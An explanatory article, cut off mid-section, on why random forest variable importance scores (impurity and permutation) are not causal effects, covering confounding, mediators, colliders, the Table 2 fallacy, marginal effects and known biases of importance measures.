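# Why a random forest's variable importance is not a causal effect, and what model-agnostic explanations can show instead

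## Three questions about a variable: use, prediction and cause

A random forest is a machine-learning model that predicts one quantity from many others, such as a house's price from its size, age and location. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001. It has few settings to tune and often predicts well, and researchers use it in fields from ecology to bioinformatics. Random forest software usually also ranks the input variables by "importance". The ranking alone does not show that changing the top variable would change the outcome, though readers often take it for a list of causes. Most of this confusion comes from the word "importance", which covers several different questions.

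The input variables of a prediction model are its features, and the quantity it should predict is the outcome, written Y. Training on past cases with recorded features and outcomes produces a prediction function f, which turns the feature values x of a new case into a prediction f(x). In a linear regression, f is a weighted sum that fits on one line. In a random forest, f is a large computer procedure, but it still takes in feature values and returns a number. The distinction between f(x) and Y matters because f(x) is a computer's calculation, while Y is the actual outcome for a house or a patient.

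A decision tree predicts by sorting cases into small groups, called cells. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (Biau and Scornet, 2015) describes the procedure step by step. All the training cases start in one cell. The algorithm splits it in two using the feature and cut-off value (age below 40, for instance) that most reduce the variance of Y within the parts. It then splits each part the same way, and stops when the cells are small; a common default leaves any cell with fewer than five cases unsplit. The tree's prediction for a new case is the average outcome of the training cases in the same cell. A forest averages the predictions of many such trees (500 by default in the R package randomForest), or takes their majority vote if the outcome is a category. The trees differ because each one grows from its own random sample of the data, and because the algorithm tries only a random subset of the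 features at each split, by default about a third of them when the outcome is a number. No step uses information about why outcomes differ between cells.

### Three meanings of "important"

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, credit the statisticians Tao Jiang and Art Owen with noticing that variable importance has at least three meanings, which can be called use, prediction and cause.

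The question of use is whether the prediction f(x) changes when the feature changes. In a linear model, a suitably scaled coefficient shows this. Owen (2022), in *Variable importance and explainable AI*, calls this a mechanical effect. Jiang and Owen (2003), in *Quasi-regression with shrinkage*, analysed a black-box function from machine learning and found that one variable acting alone accounted for more than half of the function's variance. That finding is about use, so it would hold even if the function predicted badly.

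The prediction question is whether the feature helps the model predict Y accurately. Zhao and Hastie place both of a random forest's importance scores in this category.

The causal question is whether intervening to change the feature would change the outcome in the real world, and by how much. Zhao and Hastie write that, of the three questions, only this one is about science rather than prediction.

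The three questions also need different evidence. Anyone who has the model can settle a question about use by running it. As Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) point out in *Variable importance without impossible data*, the model will return a value for any input. A question about prediction also needs recorded outcomes, preferably for cases outside the training data. A question about cause needs an experiment or assumptions about how the data arose, and neither the model nor its accuracy can supply those.

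Use and prediction are worth measuring in their own right. If an algorithm rejects someone's loan application, that person wants to know which entries on the form led to the rejection. Mase and colleagues add that an algorithm may rely heavily on a feature with no causal effect on the outcome, and that an auditor would want a measure of use to reveal this. Such a measure should therefore not give the feature a zero.

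### Study hours and grades

Zhao and Hastie have a small example in which the meanings come apart. Suppose that hours of study determine a student's grade:

Grade = α + β × Hours + ε

Here ε stands for everything else that moves the grade, and it is independent of the hours. A teacher who has the grades, and would like to estimate how long each student worked, can run the regression the other way round:

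Hours = α′ + β′ × Grade + ε′

Both equations describe the same students, but only the equation for the grade is structural. It describes how the grade comes about, so it still holds when somebody intervenes. One more hour of study raises the grade by β on average, whether the student chose it or a parent insisted. The equation for the hours can't be used this way, because the hours already spent do not change if the teacher adds a few points to the grade.

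Suppose the teacher trains a random forest to predict hours from grade alone. The forest uses the grade, since its predictions change with it. The grade also improves the predictions and, as the only feature, accounts for all of the forest's accuracy. Yet it has no causal effect on hours. More data or a better algorithm would not make the forest causal, because even the ideal prediction is the average number of hours among students with a given grade. A teacher can use that average to estimate hours, but not to find out what extra points would do.

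### Interventions and causal graphs

In most datasets, the causal direction is less obvious than in the grades example, and other variables may influence both of the variables being studied. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, adopt a practical definition of a cause as something that changes an outcome when one perturbs it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this perturbation as do(X = x), which means setting X to the value x from outside, so that whatever normally determines X no longer affects it. This differs from observing X = x. Students whom the teacher observes with a grade of 90 have studied more than the class average, but if the teacher writes 90 on every paper, which is do(Grade = 90), the average hours studied are those of the whole class.

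A causal graph represents each variable as a point, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and usually has no loops. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, describes such a graph as the story of how the variables got their values in the data. Leaving out an arrow is an assumption too, and Bashir and colleagues stress that data alone cannot prove such assumptions. Three arrangements of arrows matter most for interpreting a model.

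A confounder is a common cause of a feature and the outcome. Bashir and colleagues imagine a study in which people with more bookshelves have less gum disease, year after year and in large samples. The confounders are wealth and education, because wealthier and better-educated people own more bookshelves and also see the dentist more often. Bookshelves would therefore help a model predict gum disease from household inventories, but buying them would not protect a patient's gums.

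Confounding can also reverse a comparison, as in a 1986 study of kidney stone treatments that Glymour retells. Open surgery cleared the stones of 78.0% of patients, and a newer, less invasive procedure cleared those of 82.6%. Yet surgery did better for both small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and large ones (73.0% against 68.8%). Doctors had tended to give the newer procedure to patients with small stones, which are easier to clear. If stone size is the only confounder, one can estimate each treatment's success rate had all 700 patients received it, by weighting its rates for small and large stones by their shares of the whole group, 51% and 49%. These estimated rates under do(Treatment) are about 83% for surgery and 78% for the newer procedure, nearly the reverse of the observed rates. Such reweighting is valid only if the graph meets a requirement called the back-door condition.

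Confounding can also hide an effect. In *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024) collected prices and sales ranks for 9,212 toy cars on Amazon.com and found almost no linear relation between price and sales. On logarithmic scales, the 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from −0.008 to 0.050. Economic theory implies that raising the price of any one toy should reduce its sales. But a famous brand or a character from a popular television show raises both demand and price, which can offset the effect in the data. A seller who concluded from the association alone that price is unimportant to sales could lose a lot of money.

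A mediator is a variable through which a feature affects the outcome. For example, exercise lowers the risk of a heart attack partly by lowering cholesterol. Glymour warns that controlling for cholesterol will make exercise look less effective than it is, because this removes the part of its effect that comes through cholesterol. Similarly, exercise may add little to a prediction model that already includes cholesterol. Zhao and Hastie's wording of the causal question holds the other variables fixed, so it would also leave out the path through cholesterol. An intervention do(Exercise = x) lets cholesterol respond, which is closer to what a patient deciding whether to take up running wants to know.

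A collider is a variable that two others both affect, as diet and exercise both affect weight. Among people of the same weight, those who eat more probably also exercise more, even if the two habits are unrelated in the whole population. Holding a collider fixed creates this association, and so does selecting cases by it. Glymour recounts that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people with severe illness were more likely to get a test, and so were healthcare workers. Among those tested, healthcare workers had severe COVID much less often than others, as if the job protected them. A forest trained on these records would learn this pattern, which comes from how the cases were selected before any modelling started.

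### Five ways to be irrelevant

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes the loose notions of use, prediction and cause exact by defining when a feature has no importance. The idea comes from the null hypothesis in statistics, which states what it means for an effect to be absent before anyone measures its size. In slightly simplified notation, X is the feature under study and W is all the other features. The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

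- X is marginally irrelevant if, taken by itself, it carries no information about the outcome: Y ⊥ X.
- X is conditionally irrelevant if it carries no further information for someone who already knows the other features: Y ⊥ X | W.
- X is irrelevant for predictive risk if leaving it out does not raise the lowest average error that a chosen type of model can reach: R(W) = R(X, W), where R is that lowest error.
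- X is irrelevant to the function if changing it never changes the prediction: f(x, w) = f(x′, w) for all values x, x′ and w.
- X is causally irrelevant if no intervention on it changes the distribution of the outcome: P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y | do(X = x′)) for all x and x′.

Irrelevance to the function concerns use, and causal irrelevance concerns cause. The other three kinds of irrelevance all concern prediction, which is one reason two analysts can both say they measured predictive importance and still disagree. Predictive risk also depends on the type of model and the measure of error, so a feature can be irrelevant for one type of model but not for another.

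Raskutti and colleagues also distinguish between a feature being irrelevant to the function everywhere, in a neighbourhood of one case, and at a single point. They define irrelevance at a point as a slope ∂f/∂x of zero. This definition is of little use for a random forest, whose prediction function consists of flat steps. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, whether or not the feature matters to the predictions.

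A feature can be relevant in one sense and irrelevant in another, as an example that Bashir and colleagues use for another purpose shows. Yellow fingertips, stained by cigarettes, may help to predict gum disease. Suppose that a dataset also contains an accurate and complete record of how much each person has smoked, and that the stain adds no further information about the gums. Yellow fingertips are then marginally relevant, because smokers have more gum disease. They are conditionally irrelevant, and a model flexible enough to use the smoking record fully predicts just as well without them. They are also causally irrelevant, because cleaning the fingers does not affect the gums. A fitted forest may still use them. At some cuts, the random subset of features will contain the fingertips but not the smoking record, and the algorithm will cut on the fingertips as the best available substitute.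 They would then be relevant to the function and would probably receive a positive importance score.

Under some assumptions, some of these conclusions must agree. For example, marginal and causal irrelevance coincide if the feature is randomly assigned. Without such assumptions, Raskutti and colleagues argue, analysts should not swap one importance method for another, or test them against each other, unless the methods assess the same kind of irrelevance.

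They find the same ambiguity in arguments about fair algorithms. Most people agree that a protected attribute such as race should be irrelevant, but they disagree about what "irrelevant" means. Here the attribute's relevance is to the prediction instead of the outcome. Demographic parity, a common standard, requires predictions to be independent of the attribute, which is marginal irrelevance. Counterfactual fairness requires predictions to stay the same under an intervention on the attribute, which is causal irrelevance. Withholding race from the model ensures neither. According to Mase and colleagues, COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, did not use race, so race was irrelevant to its prediction function. Its predictions could still vary with race through features associated with race.

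### A causal claim about the model

"The feature affects the prediction" is a causal claim. It means that changing an input would change f(x). Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat a model's inputs as causes of its output in this sense, and they distinguish the true feature of an object from the value entered into the algorithm. For a house, the true feature is its floor area and the input is the number in the form. The two normally agree, but overwriting the number changes the predicted price without changing the house.

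This separation explains why causal claims about a model are much easier to establish than causal claims about the world. A computer program's inputs determine its output, and that is all one needs to know to test what changing an input does. It doesn't matter how floor area, age and location affect one another outside the computer, or whether the outcome causes the features, as when a model predicts hours of study from grades. One can run the experiment on the model in a fraction of a second and repeat it for every case. Building a real extension, by contrast, may change the garden, the property tax and the price, and the training data don't show what happens when owners build one unless they include such cases, free of confounding. Yet people describe both experiments in nearly the same words, and dropping "predicted" from "floor area drives the predicted price" turns a claim about the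 model into a claim about the world.

Even for the model, the question "how much does this feature matter?" has no single answer. Owen lists the choices involved in changing an input: which value to start from, which value to change it to, where to hold the other features, and how to combine the resulting differences into one number. If the features are independent and don't interact, the choice of where to hold the others no longer matters, but the remaining choices can still change the ranking. For example, a feature with a steep effect over a narrow range of values may rank high by its largest slope and low by the variance it accounts for. Owen thinks the right measure depends on the analyst's goals.

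Explaining one particular prediction is harder still, because it means reasoning from an effect back to its causes. Mase and colleagues compare it to explaining why a candidate lost an election by 10,000 votes. An issue that lost her 11,000 votes could fairly be blamed, but there may be ten such issues, each of which, alone or together with others, swung more than 10,000 votes. Even if every "what if" about the count had a definite answer, we would still need a rule for dividing the blame. Prediction methods can be compared on new data once the true outcomes are known, but Mase and colleagues don't expect a similar test to settle which rule for dividing credit is best, because there are no known true shares to compare the results with.

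## Why a random forest has no coefficients

Linear regression gives every feature a coefficient, and many readers expect something similar from a random forest. A linear model of house prices with two features has the form

f(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Suppose x₁ is floor area in square metres and b₁ is 2,000. Each extra square metre then raises the predicted price by $2,000, whatever the size or age (x₂) of the house. The coefficient's sign gives the direction of the change, and its units are dollars per square metre. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) describes such coefficients as the ideal way to express a feature's effect on predictions.

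The coefficient is constant only because the analyst chose a formula that makes it so. If the formula also contains a product term b₃x₁x₂, one more unit of x₁ adds b₁ + b₃x₂ to the prediction, which depends on x₂. In logistic regression, which predicts probabilities, one more unit of a feature adds a constant amount only to the log odds. With a coefficient of 0.7, it raises a probability of 50% to 67%, but a probability of 1% only to 2%. Linear regression fits a single slope even when the true relation is curved. If Y is x² plus a little noise, and x is spread evenly between −5 and 5, the fitted slope is about zero, although x determines nearly all the variation in Y.

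### A forest of two trees

A forest has no such formula. Liu, Luong and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Random Forests by Smoothing*, write its prediction as a weighted average of the training outcomes. A training case gets more weight when more trees put it in the same cell as the new case, and when fewer other training cases share that cell. The weights therefore apply to training cases, not features, and they change abruptly when the new case crosses a cut. A linear regression's prediction is also a weighted sum of training outcomes, but its weights change linearly with the new case's features, so one coefficient per feature can summarise them.

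Two small trees are enough to show the difference. Tree A predicts 10 if x₁ is below 3. Otherwise it predicts 14 if x₂ is below 5 and 20 if not. Tree B predicts 12 if x₁ is below 6 and 18 if not. Averaging them gives these predictions:

| | x₂ below 5 | x₂ at least 5 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ below 3 | 11 | 11 |
| x₁ from 3 to just below 6 | 13 | 16 |
| x₁ at least 6 | 16 | 19 |

Moving x₁ from 2.5 to 3.5 adds 2 to the prediction when x₂ is 2, and 5 when x₂ is 7. Moving it from 4 to 5 adds nothing for either value of x₂, because neither tree has a cut there. The change in the prediction also isn't proportional to the size of the step, as it would be in a linear model. With x₂ at 2, raising x₁ from 2.5 by one, two or three units adds 2, while raising it by four units adds 5, because x₁ also crosses the cut at 6.

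Dividing the change by the length of the step does not give a stable slope either. With x₂ at 2, a step of 1 across the cut at 3 gives a slope of 2, a step of 0.1 gives 20, and a step of 0.01 gives 200. Anywhere else, a short enough step stays inside one cell and gives a slope of zero. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the cuts.

A real forest averages the predictions of hundreds of trees. In a forest of 500, a jump in one tree moves the average by only a five-hundredth of the jump's height. The trees' cuts also fall in slightly different places, so the many small steps can look like a smooth slope from a distance. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* (2025) uses this to estimate gradients from a forest by comparing predictions a finite distance apart. The exact derivative is still useless, because an average of step functions is itself a step function.

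### Steps and averages in place of a coefficient

The simplest replacement is the change in the prediction for a chosen step h:

f(x₁ + h, x₂) − f(x₁, x₂)

Scholbeck and colleagues call this a forward marginal effect, and *fmeffects* (2023) introduces an R package that computes it for any fitted model. Like a coefficient, it has a sign, and it is in the units of the prediction, but it applies only to one case and one step. The analyst has to choose the step, and a sensible choice depends on the question and on the feature's units. For example, a one-kilogram change in body weight is a step of 1 if the data record weight in kilograms and 1,000 if they record it in grams. One standard deviation of the feature is also a common choice.

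A large change in a feature can take a case outside the range of the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a forest on the curve Y = x² plus noise, with x between −5 and 5, and computed the effect of adding 1 to x. The results became erratic for cases with x above 4, because adding 1 took them past 5. The forest has no splits beyond 5, so its prediction stays flat there while the true curve keeps rising. From 4.5 to 5.5, the true curve rises by 10.

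To get one number for the whole dataset, analysts average these changes over the n observed cases:

AME = (1/n) Σᵢ [f(x₁⁽ⁱ⁾ + h, x₂⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(x₁⁽ⁱ⁾, x₂⁽ⁱ⁾)]

This is the average marginal effect. In the two-tree forest, suppose x₁ is spread evenly from 0 to 8 and, at every value of x₁, half the cases have x₂ below 5. Raising x₁ by 1 moves an eighth of the cases across the cut at 3, which raises their predictions by 2 or 5 depending on x₂, and another eighth across the cut at 6, which raises theirs by 3. The average marginal effect is (3.5 + 3)/8, or about 0.81. No case's prediction changes by 0.81, and three quarters of the predictions don't change at all. If every x₁ were between 3 and 4.5, the same forest would have an average marginal effect of zero. The effect depends on the population as well as the model, so it can't be carried over to new cases as a linear model's coefficient can.

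Some analysts instead start the step from a single artificial case that has the average value of every feature. In the example, that case has x₁ = 4, where a step of 1 does not change the prediction, so this "marginal effect at the means" is zero.

Averages can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. On the curve Y = x², adding 1 to x changes Y by between −9 and +11 for starting values from −5 to 5, but the average change over that range is only 1. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore argue against summarising a nonlinear model in one average. They propose using a regression tree to divide the cases into groups with similar effects and reporting an average for each group. Reporting the spread of the individual effects also helps, especially for a forest, to show whether the predictions for many cases changed a little or a few cases crossed a large jump.

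Klyne and Shah (2023), in *Average partial effect estimation using double machine learning*, estimate a slightly different quantity, the average slope of the true relation between the features and the mean outcome. The forest only approximates this relation. If the relation is a straight line in x plus any function of the other features, the average slope equals the linear coefficient. In general, it also equals the average slope of the partial dependence curve, which plots the average prediction as one feature varies. Accurate predictions do not guarantee a good estimate of the average slope, because a function can be close to the truth everywhere and still have the wrong slopes, as a fine staircase laid over a ramp does.

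Klyne and Shah deal with this by smoothing the forest after training, which replaces each prediction with a weighted average of the predictions around it. The smoothed function has usable slopes, but they depend on how widely it averages. Liu and colleagues, who smooth forests in a similar way to improve their predictions, explain that almost no smoothing leaves the original steps in place, while unlimited smoothing gives every case the same prediction. Klyne and Shah prove that, under mild conditions, their version recovers the true slopes as the data grow. They combine it with double machine learning, a method for removing certain biases from such estimates, to obtain confidence intervals.

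### Why importance has no sign

The importance scores in random forest software measure something else again. Permutation importance, for example, is the rise in prediction error when one shuffles a feature's values across cases. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) works out what this becomes in a linear model with accurately estimated coefficients, using squared error. Shuffling gives each case another case's value x′ in place of its own value x, which moves the prediction by b(x′ − x). The average squared error then rises by the average square of this movement:

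b² × E[(x′ − x)²] = 2b² Var(x)

Squaring b removes the sign. Suppose predicted house prices rise by $2,000 per square metre of floor area and fall by $1,000 per year of age, and the standard deviations are 20 square metres and 40 years. Both features then have an importance of 3.2 billion squared dollars. A buyer cannot tell from this figure which of the two raises the price, or what another square metre is worth. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, define importance as a variance of the predictions rather than a rise in error, but in a linear model with standardised features their measure also equals b².

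In a random forest, the relationship between a variable and the prediction may not have a single sign. A forest trained on the curve Y = x² would give x a very high importance, although raising x lowers the prediction when x is negative and raises it when x is positive.

*ggRandomForests* (2015) explains that a negative permutation importance means the forest predicted better after the feature was shuffled, usually a sign that the feature was no more useful than noise. It does not mean that the feature lowers the outcome. In that guide's forest for house values around Boston, the two most important features are the share of lower-status residents and the average number of rooms. Both scores are positive, even though values are lower where the first is high and higher where the second is high.

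### The Table 2 fallacy

An analyst who wants signs, units and constant effects could use linear regression instead. Its coefficients would still describe associations, meaning how the average outcome differs between cases that differ in one feature and match on all the others included. The regression alone would not show that the feature causes the difference.

In a typical medical article, Table 1 describes the patients and Table 2 lists the estimates from a regression. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) introduced its title as a name for the habit of reading every row of Table 2 as the same kind of causal effect. Its example is a hypothetical study of whether HIV infection raises the ten-year risk of stroke. Age and smoking affect the risk of both infection and stroke, and age also affects smoking. The analyst therefore includes age and smoking as confounders in a logistic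 regression. If there are no other confounders and the regression has the right form, the HIV coefficient measures the total effect of infection on the log odds of stroke.

The smoking coefficient in the same regression is only a direct effect. HIV is a mediator between smoking and stroke, so the coefficient leaves out the part of smoking's effect that comes through infection. The age coefficient likewise leaves out any effect of age that comes through smoking or HIV.

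A direct effect can even have the opposite sign from the total effect. Suppose every dollar a shop spends on advertising brings in 0.2 extra visitors, and every visitor adds $8 to its profit. Each dollar spent then earns $1.60, so it raises profit by 60 cents. A regression of profit on visitors and advertising would give advertising a coefficient of −1, because with the number of visitors fixed, only the cost is left. An owner who read this as the total effect of advertising would cancel a profitable campaign. The coefficient for visitors, 8, would correctly measure their effect on profit if advertising is the only confounder.

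An unmeasured variable can bias some coefficients in a regression but not others. Westreich and Greenland add an unmeasured variable U that affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient is still valid, since U is connected to HIV only through smoking, which the regression holds fixed. The smoking coefficient mixes the effect of smoking with that of U. The age coefficient is also biased. Age and U are unrelated in the population, but both affect smoking, so holding smoking fixed makes them associated (collider bias).

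DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy* explains that a single regression therefore usually supports at most one total effect. In the version of the HIV example without U, estimating the total effects of HIV, smoking and age would take three regressions. The regression for HIV would include all the features, the one for smoking would leave out HIV, and the one for age would include only age.

Researchers disagree about what to do with the other coefficients. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, says they are not worth reporting. Westreich and Greenland would allow them if the text identifies them as direct effects, which are sometimes useful, for instance in judging how far off a different HIV study might be because it did not record smoking. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies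 in Biomedical Research*, also defend tables of these coefficients as descriptions, especially early in an outbreak, as long as nobody calls the associations risk factors or protective effects. None of them would accept reading all the coefficients from one regression as total effects. Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy*, found this mistake still common, and Westreich, Edwards and Van Smeden (2021), in *Comment on Williamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)*, raised it as a concern about a study of risk factors for death from COVID-19.

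A forest trained on HIV, smoking and age has the same problem. Comparing its predictions for a smoker and a non-smoker with the same HIV status leaves out the effect of smoking that passes through HIV status, just as the regression coefficient does. Averaging many such comparisons also leaves it out.

### College degrees and a missing variable

A simulation shows the problem in numbers, because its author knows the true effects. In scikit-learn's *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, a tutorial for a widely used machine-learning library, the computer generates 10,000 people with a given ability, work experience and parental wage. Ability and parental wages make a college degree more likely. The program then computes each person's hourly wage:

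Wage = 2 × Degree + 5 × Ability + 0.2 × Experience + 1 × Parental wage + noise

A degree therefore causes a wage increase of exactly 2 per hour. The tutorial fits a linear regression to 80% of the people and tests it on the rest. With all four features, the regression recovers the true coefficients almost exactly and accounts for 97.5% of the variation in wages (R² = 0.975).

The tutorial then leaves out ability, which real surveys rarely measure well. R² falls only slightly, to 0.968, but the coefficient for a degree becomes much too high. The simulation's formulas imply that graduates score about 0.19 higher on ability than non-graduates with similar parents. Each point of ability is worth 5 per hour, so omitting it adds almost 1 to the degree's coefficient, which becomes about 3 instead of 2. Someone using that coefficient to decide whether to pay for college would overestimate the gain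 by about half.

This problem barely shows in the accuracy on new people, because predictions are almost as good without ability. Parental wages produce about four fifths of the variation in wages, and ability produces very little. The degree also stands in for part of the missing information about ability, which helps prediction but makes the degree's coefficient wrong as a causal effect.

Replacing the linear regression with a random forest would not fix the estimate. A forest has no coefficient for a degree, but one can switch the degree on and off for each person and average the change in predicted wage. For a well-trained forest that does not include ability, this average would also be close to 3, because graduates in the training data do earn that much more than otherwise similar non-graduates. If the simulation instead assigned degrees by coin toss, graduates and non-graduates would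 have the same ability on average. With enough data, the regression coefficient and the forest's average change would then both be close to 2, even without ability in the data.

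## The two importance scores that random forests report

Random forest software usually reports two importance scores instead of coefficients. One is permutation importance, the shuffling score from the previous section. The other, impurity importance, adds up how much the splits on a feature improved the trees' fit to the training data. According to *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), impurity importance is the default in most packages. Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues (2018), in *Beware Default Random Forest Importances*, attribute this to speed. The algorithm already calculates each split's improvement as it grows the trees, whereas permutation importance requires many additional predictions. The two scores can rank the same features very differently.

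### Adding up the splits

The impurity of a cell measures how mixed its outcomes are. For an outcome with two categories, the usual measure is the Gini impurity. If a share p of the cases in the cell are positive, it equals

2p(1 − p)

Gini impurity is 0 when all the cases have the same outcome and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half are positive. For numerical outcomes, forests use the variance instead.

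Suppose a tree starts with eight patients, four of whom have a disease, so the impurity is 0.5. A cut on age puts the four younger patients, one of whom is ill, in one cell and the four older patients, three of whom are ill, in the other. Each new cell has an impurity of 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. The average impurity falls from 0.5 to 0.375, so age gets a credit of 0.125.

Now suppose that a cut on blood pressure separates the one ill younger patient from the three healthy ones. The cut removes all of the cell's impurity of 0.375, but the cell holds only half of the patients, so blood pressure's importance score increases by half of 0.375, or 0.1875. If a cut on cholesterol does the same for the older patients, its score also increases by 0.1875.

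Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, write the general rule for the importance of feature Xⱼ in one tree as a sum over all the splits t that use Xⱼ:

Σₜ (Nₜ / n) × Δₜ

Here Nₜ is the number of cases in the cell before the split, n is the number in the tree's sample, and Δₜ is the fall in impurity. The forest's score for the feature is the average of these sums over all trees.

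The three credits in the example add up to 0.5, the impurity at the start. Credits add up to the starting impurity in every tree that keeps splitting until its cells are pure, whether or not the features are related to the outcome. The two lower cuts also received more credit than the cut on age, although each involved only four patients, and a perfect cut among so few is often due to chance.

### Why noise can score well

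A column of random numbers could easily have replaced blood pressure. Among four patients, the ill one has the highest or lowest random number half the time, and a single cut then isolates her. A yes/no feature made by tossing a coin for each patient would isolate her only one time in eight. Features that offer many places to cut are therefore more likely to separate patients well by chance.

*Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) demonstrated this with simulated data. Each dataset had 120 cases, a two-category outcome and five features. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first experiment, none of the features was related to the outcome, so a fair score would have been about the same for all of them. Across 1,000 datasets, impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and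 those with many categories. In the second experiment, the two-category feature was informative, with 70% of the cases in one category positive, against 30% in the other. Its average impurity importance was only slightly higher than before, and the uninformative features with more possible splits still scored higher.

A split divides a feature's categories into two groups. Two categories allow one split, four unordered categories allow seven, and twenty allow 524,287. The algorithm tries the possible splits and keeps the one with the largest improvement, which is like running many statistical tests and reporting the best result. A feature with more possible splits therefore has a better chance of producing a large improvement by luck.

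Parr and colleagues trained a forest to predict how much interest New York apartment listings would attract (low, medium or high), and added a column of random numbers to the features. The random column ranked well above the number of bedrooms by impurity importance, but last by permutation importance.

Many possible splits would do less harm if a bad split could lose credit. But Li and colleagues point out that no split can increase the impurity of the training data, so a noise feature's score can only grow as the tree gets deeper. If every feature is noise and the trees grow until each cell is pure, the features' scores in a tree add up to the entire variance of the outcome in its sample. Li and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the total credit that noise features can expect, assuming that they are independent of the relevant ones. The limit is proportional to

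d × log(np) / m

where d is the maximum depth of the trees, p is the number of features and m is the smallest number of cases allowed in a cell. Larger cells therefore help. More data alone does not lower the limit if the trees still split down to the same small cells, and random forests normally do split that far.

### Corrections to impurity importance

Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, divide the corrections into new ways of growing trees and adjustments to the score afterwards. Strobl and colleagues recommend growing the trees differently. Their algorithm first picks a feature with a statistical test that accounts for its number of categories, then looks for the best cut. They also draw each tree's sample without replacement, because the usual method of drawing with replacement includes some cases more than once, which strengthens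 accidental associations, especially for features with many categories.

The main adjustments after training use artificial features or new cases. In the first approach, the analyst adds features known to be useless, measures their importance scores, and subtracts these from the real features' scores as an estimate of the bias. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) presents a version that is almost as fast to compute as the ordinary score.

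Li and colleagues compute importance on the cases that a tree's random sample left out, called its out-of-bag cases. They record how far each split on a feature moves the prediction for an out-of-bag case, multiply this by the case's actual outcome, and average over the cases. If the feature is noise, the movements are unrelated to the outcomes of these cases, so the average is about zero and can be negative. Recomputing the fall in impurity on these cases doesn't work, because splitting a group of cases cannot raise its impurity and the score could therefore never be negative.

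Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated cases with 50 features, of which five affected the outcome weakly. These five had few possible values, which is the hardest situation for impurity importance. They measured the probability that a relevant feature scores higher than a noise feature, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. For classification with fully grown trees, ordinary impurity importance got 0.12, meaning that it usually ranked noise features above relevant ones. The corrected score got 0.76. Requiring at least 100 cases per cell raised the ordinary score's result to 0.63. Permutation importance got 0.49. Li and colleagues suspect this was because the signal was weak, so the forest predicted poorly and shuffling even a relevant feature made little difference.

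Corrections like these remove credit for accidental patterns in the training data, but not for real associations that aren't causal. The bookshelves that help to predict gum disease, for example, would keep their credit after any of these corrections.

### Shuffling one feature

Breiman's other score, permutation importance, also uses out-of-bag cases. A sample drawn with replacement leaves out about 37% of the training cases, which can then serve as test data for that tree. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, describe the procedure. The software measures a tree's error on its out-of-bag cases, shuffles one feature's values among them, and measures the error again with everything else unchanged. It repeats this for all T trees and averages the differences:

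Importance(Xⱼ) = (1/T) Σₜ [error of tree t with Xⱼ shuffled − error of tree t without shuffling]

The error is the share of wrong classifications, or the mean squared error if the outcome is a number. A tree that never splits on Xⱼ adds zero to the sum.

Only the out-of-bag cases are specific to forests. For any other model, an analyst can set aside some cases before training, shuffle one column of them, and compare the model's error before and after, without retraining it. Parr and colleagues advise against using the training cases for this, for the same reason that analysts shouldn't judge a model's accuracy on them.

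Some packages divide the score by its standard error. In 2007, Strobl and colleagues recommended against interpreting the size of this scaled score, because in the standard R package it depends on the number of trees. They also recommended repeating the analysis with different random seeds, since each shuffle gives a slightly different score.

Permutation importance avoids the worst of the split-point bias. In the 2007 simulation, the useless features had average scores close to zero. But the scores of features with many categories varied much more from one dataset to the next, so in a single study one of them could rank first by chance. When the informative feature shifted the share of positive cases only from 45% to 55%, it had the highest raw score in 19% of the datasets, about the 20% expected from picking one of the five features at random. When the shift was from 30% to 70%, it ranked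 first in 93%. The paper's recommended forests, with samples drawn without replacement, raised these figures to 37% and 99%.

For a linear model, the expected score per case is the signless 2b² Var(x) from the previous section. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, extend this to any additive model, in which each feature contributes its own curve fⱼ and the prediction is the sum of the curves. If the model has learned the true curves, the score is

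2 Var(fⱼ(Xⱼ))

For the earlier curve Y = x² plus noise, the score for x is 2 Var(x²), or about 111. A linear regression would have a slope near zero and give x almost no importance. Permutation importance describes a feature's value to a particular model, so a different model of the same data can give a different score.

Ramosaj and Pauly (2019), in *Asymptotic Unbiasedness of the Permutation Importance Measure in Random Forest Models*, proved a more general result for forests that predict numbers. Under some technical conditions, irrelevant features have an expected score of exactly zero, and the expected scores of relevant features approach the correct values as the data grow. One condition is that the features are independent of one another, which is seldom true of real data.

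### Hooker and Mentch's simulation

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested what happens when two features are correlated. They generated an outcome from ten features with known coefficients:

Y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

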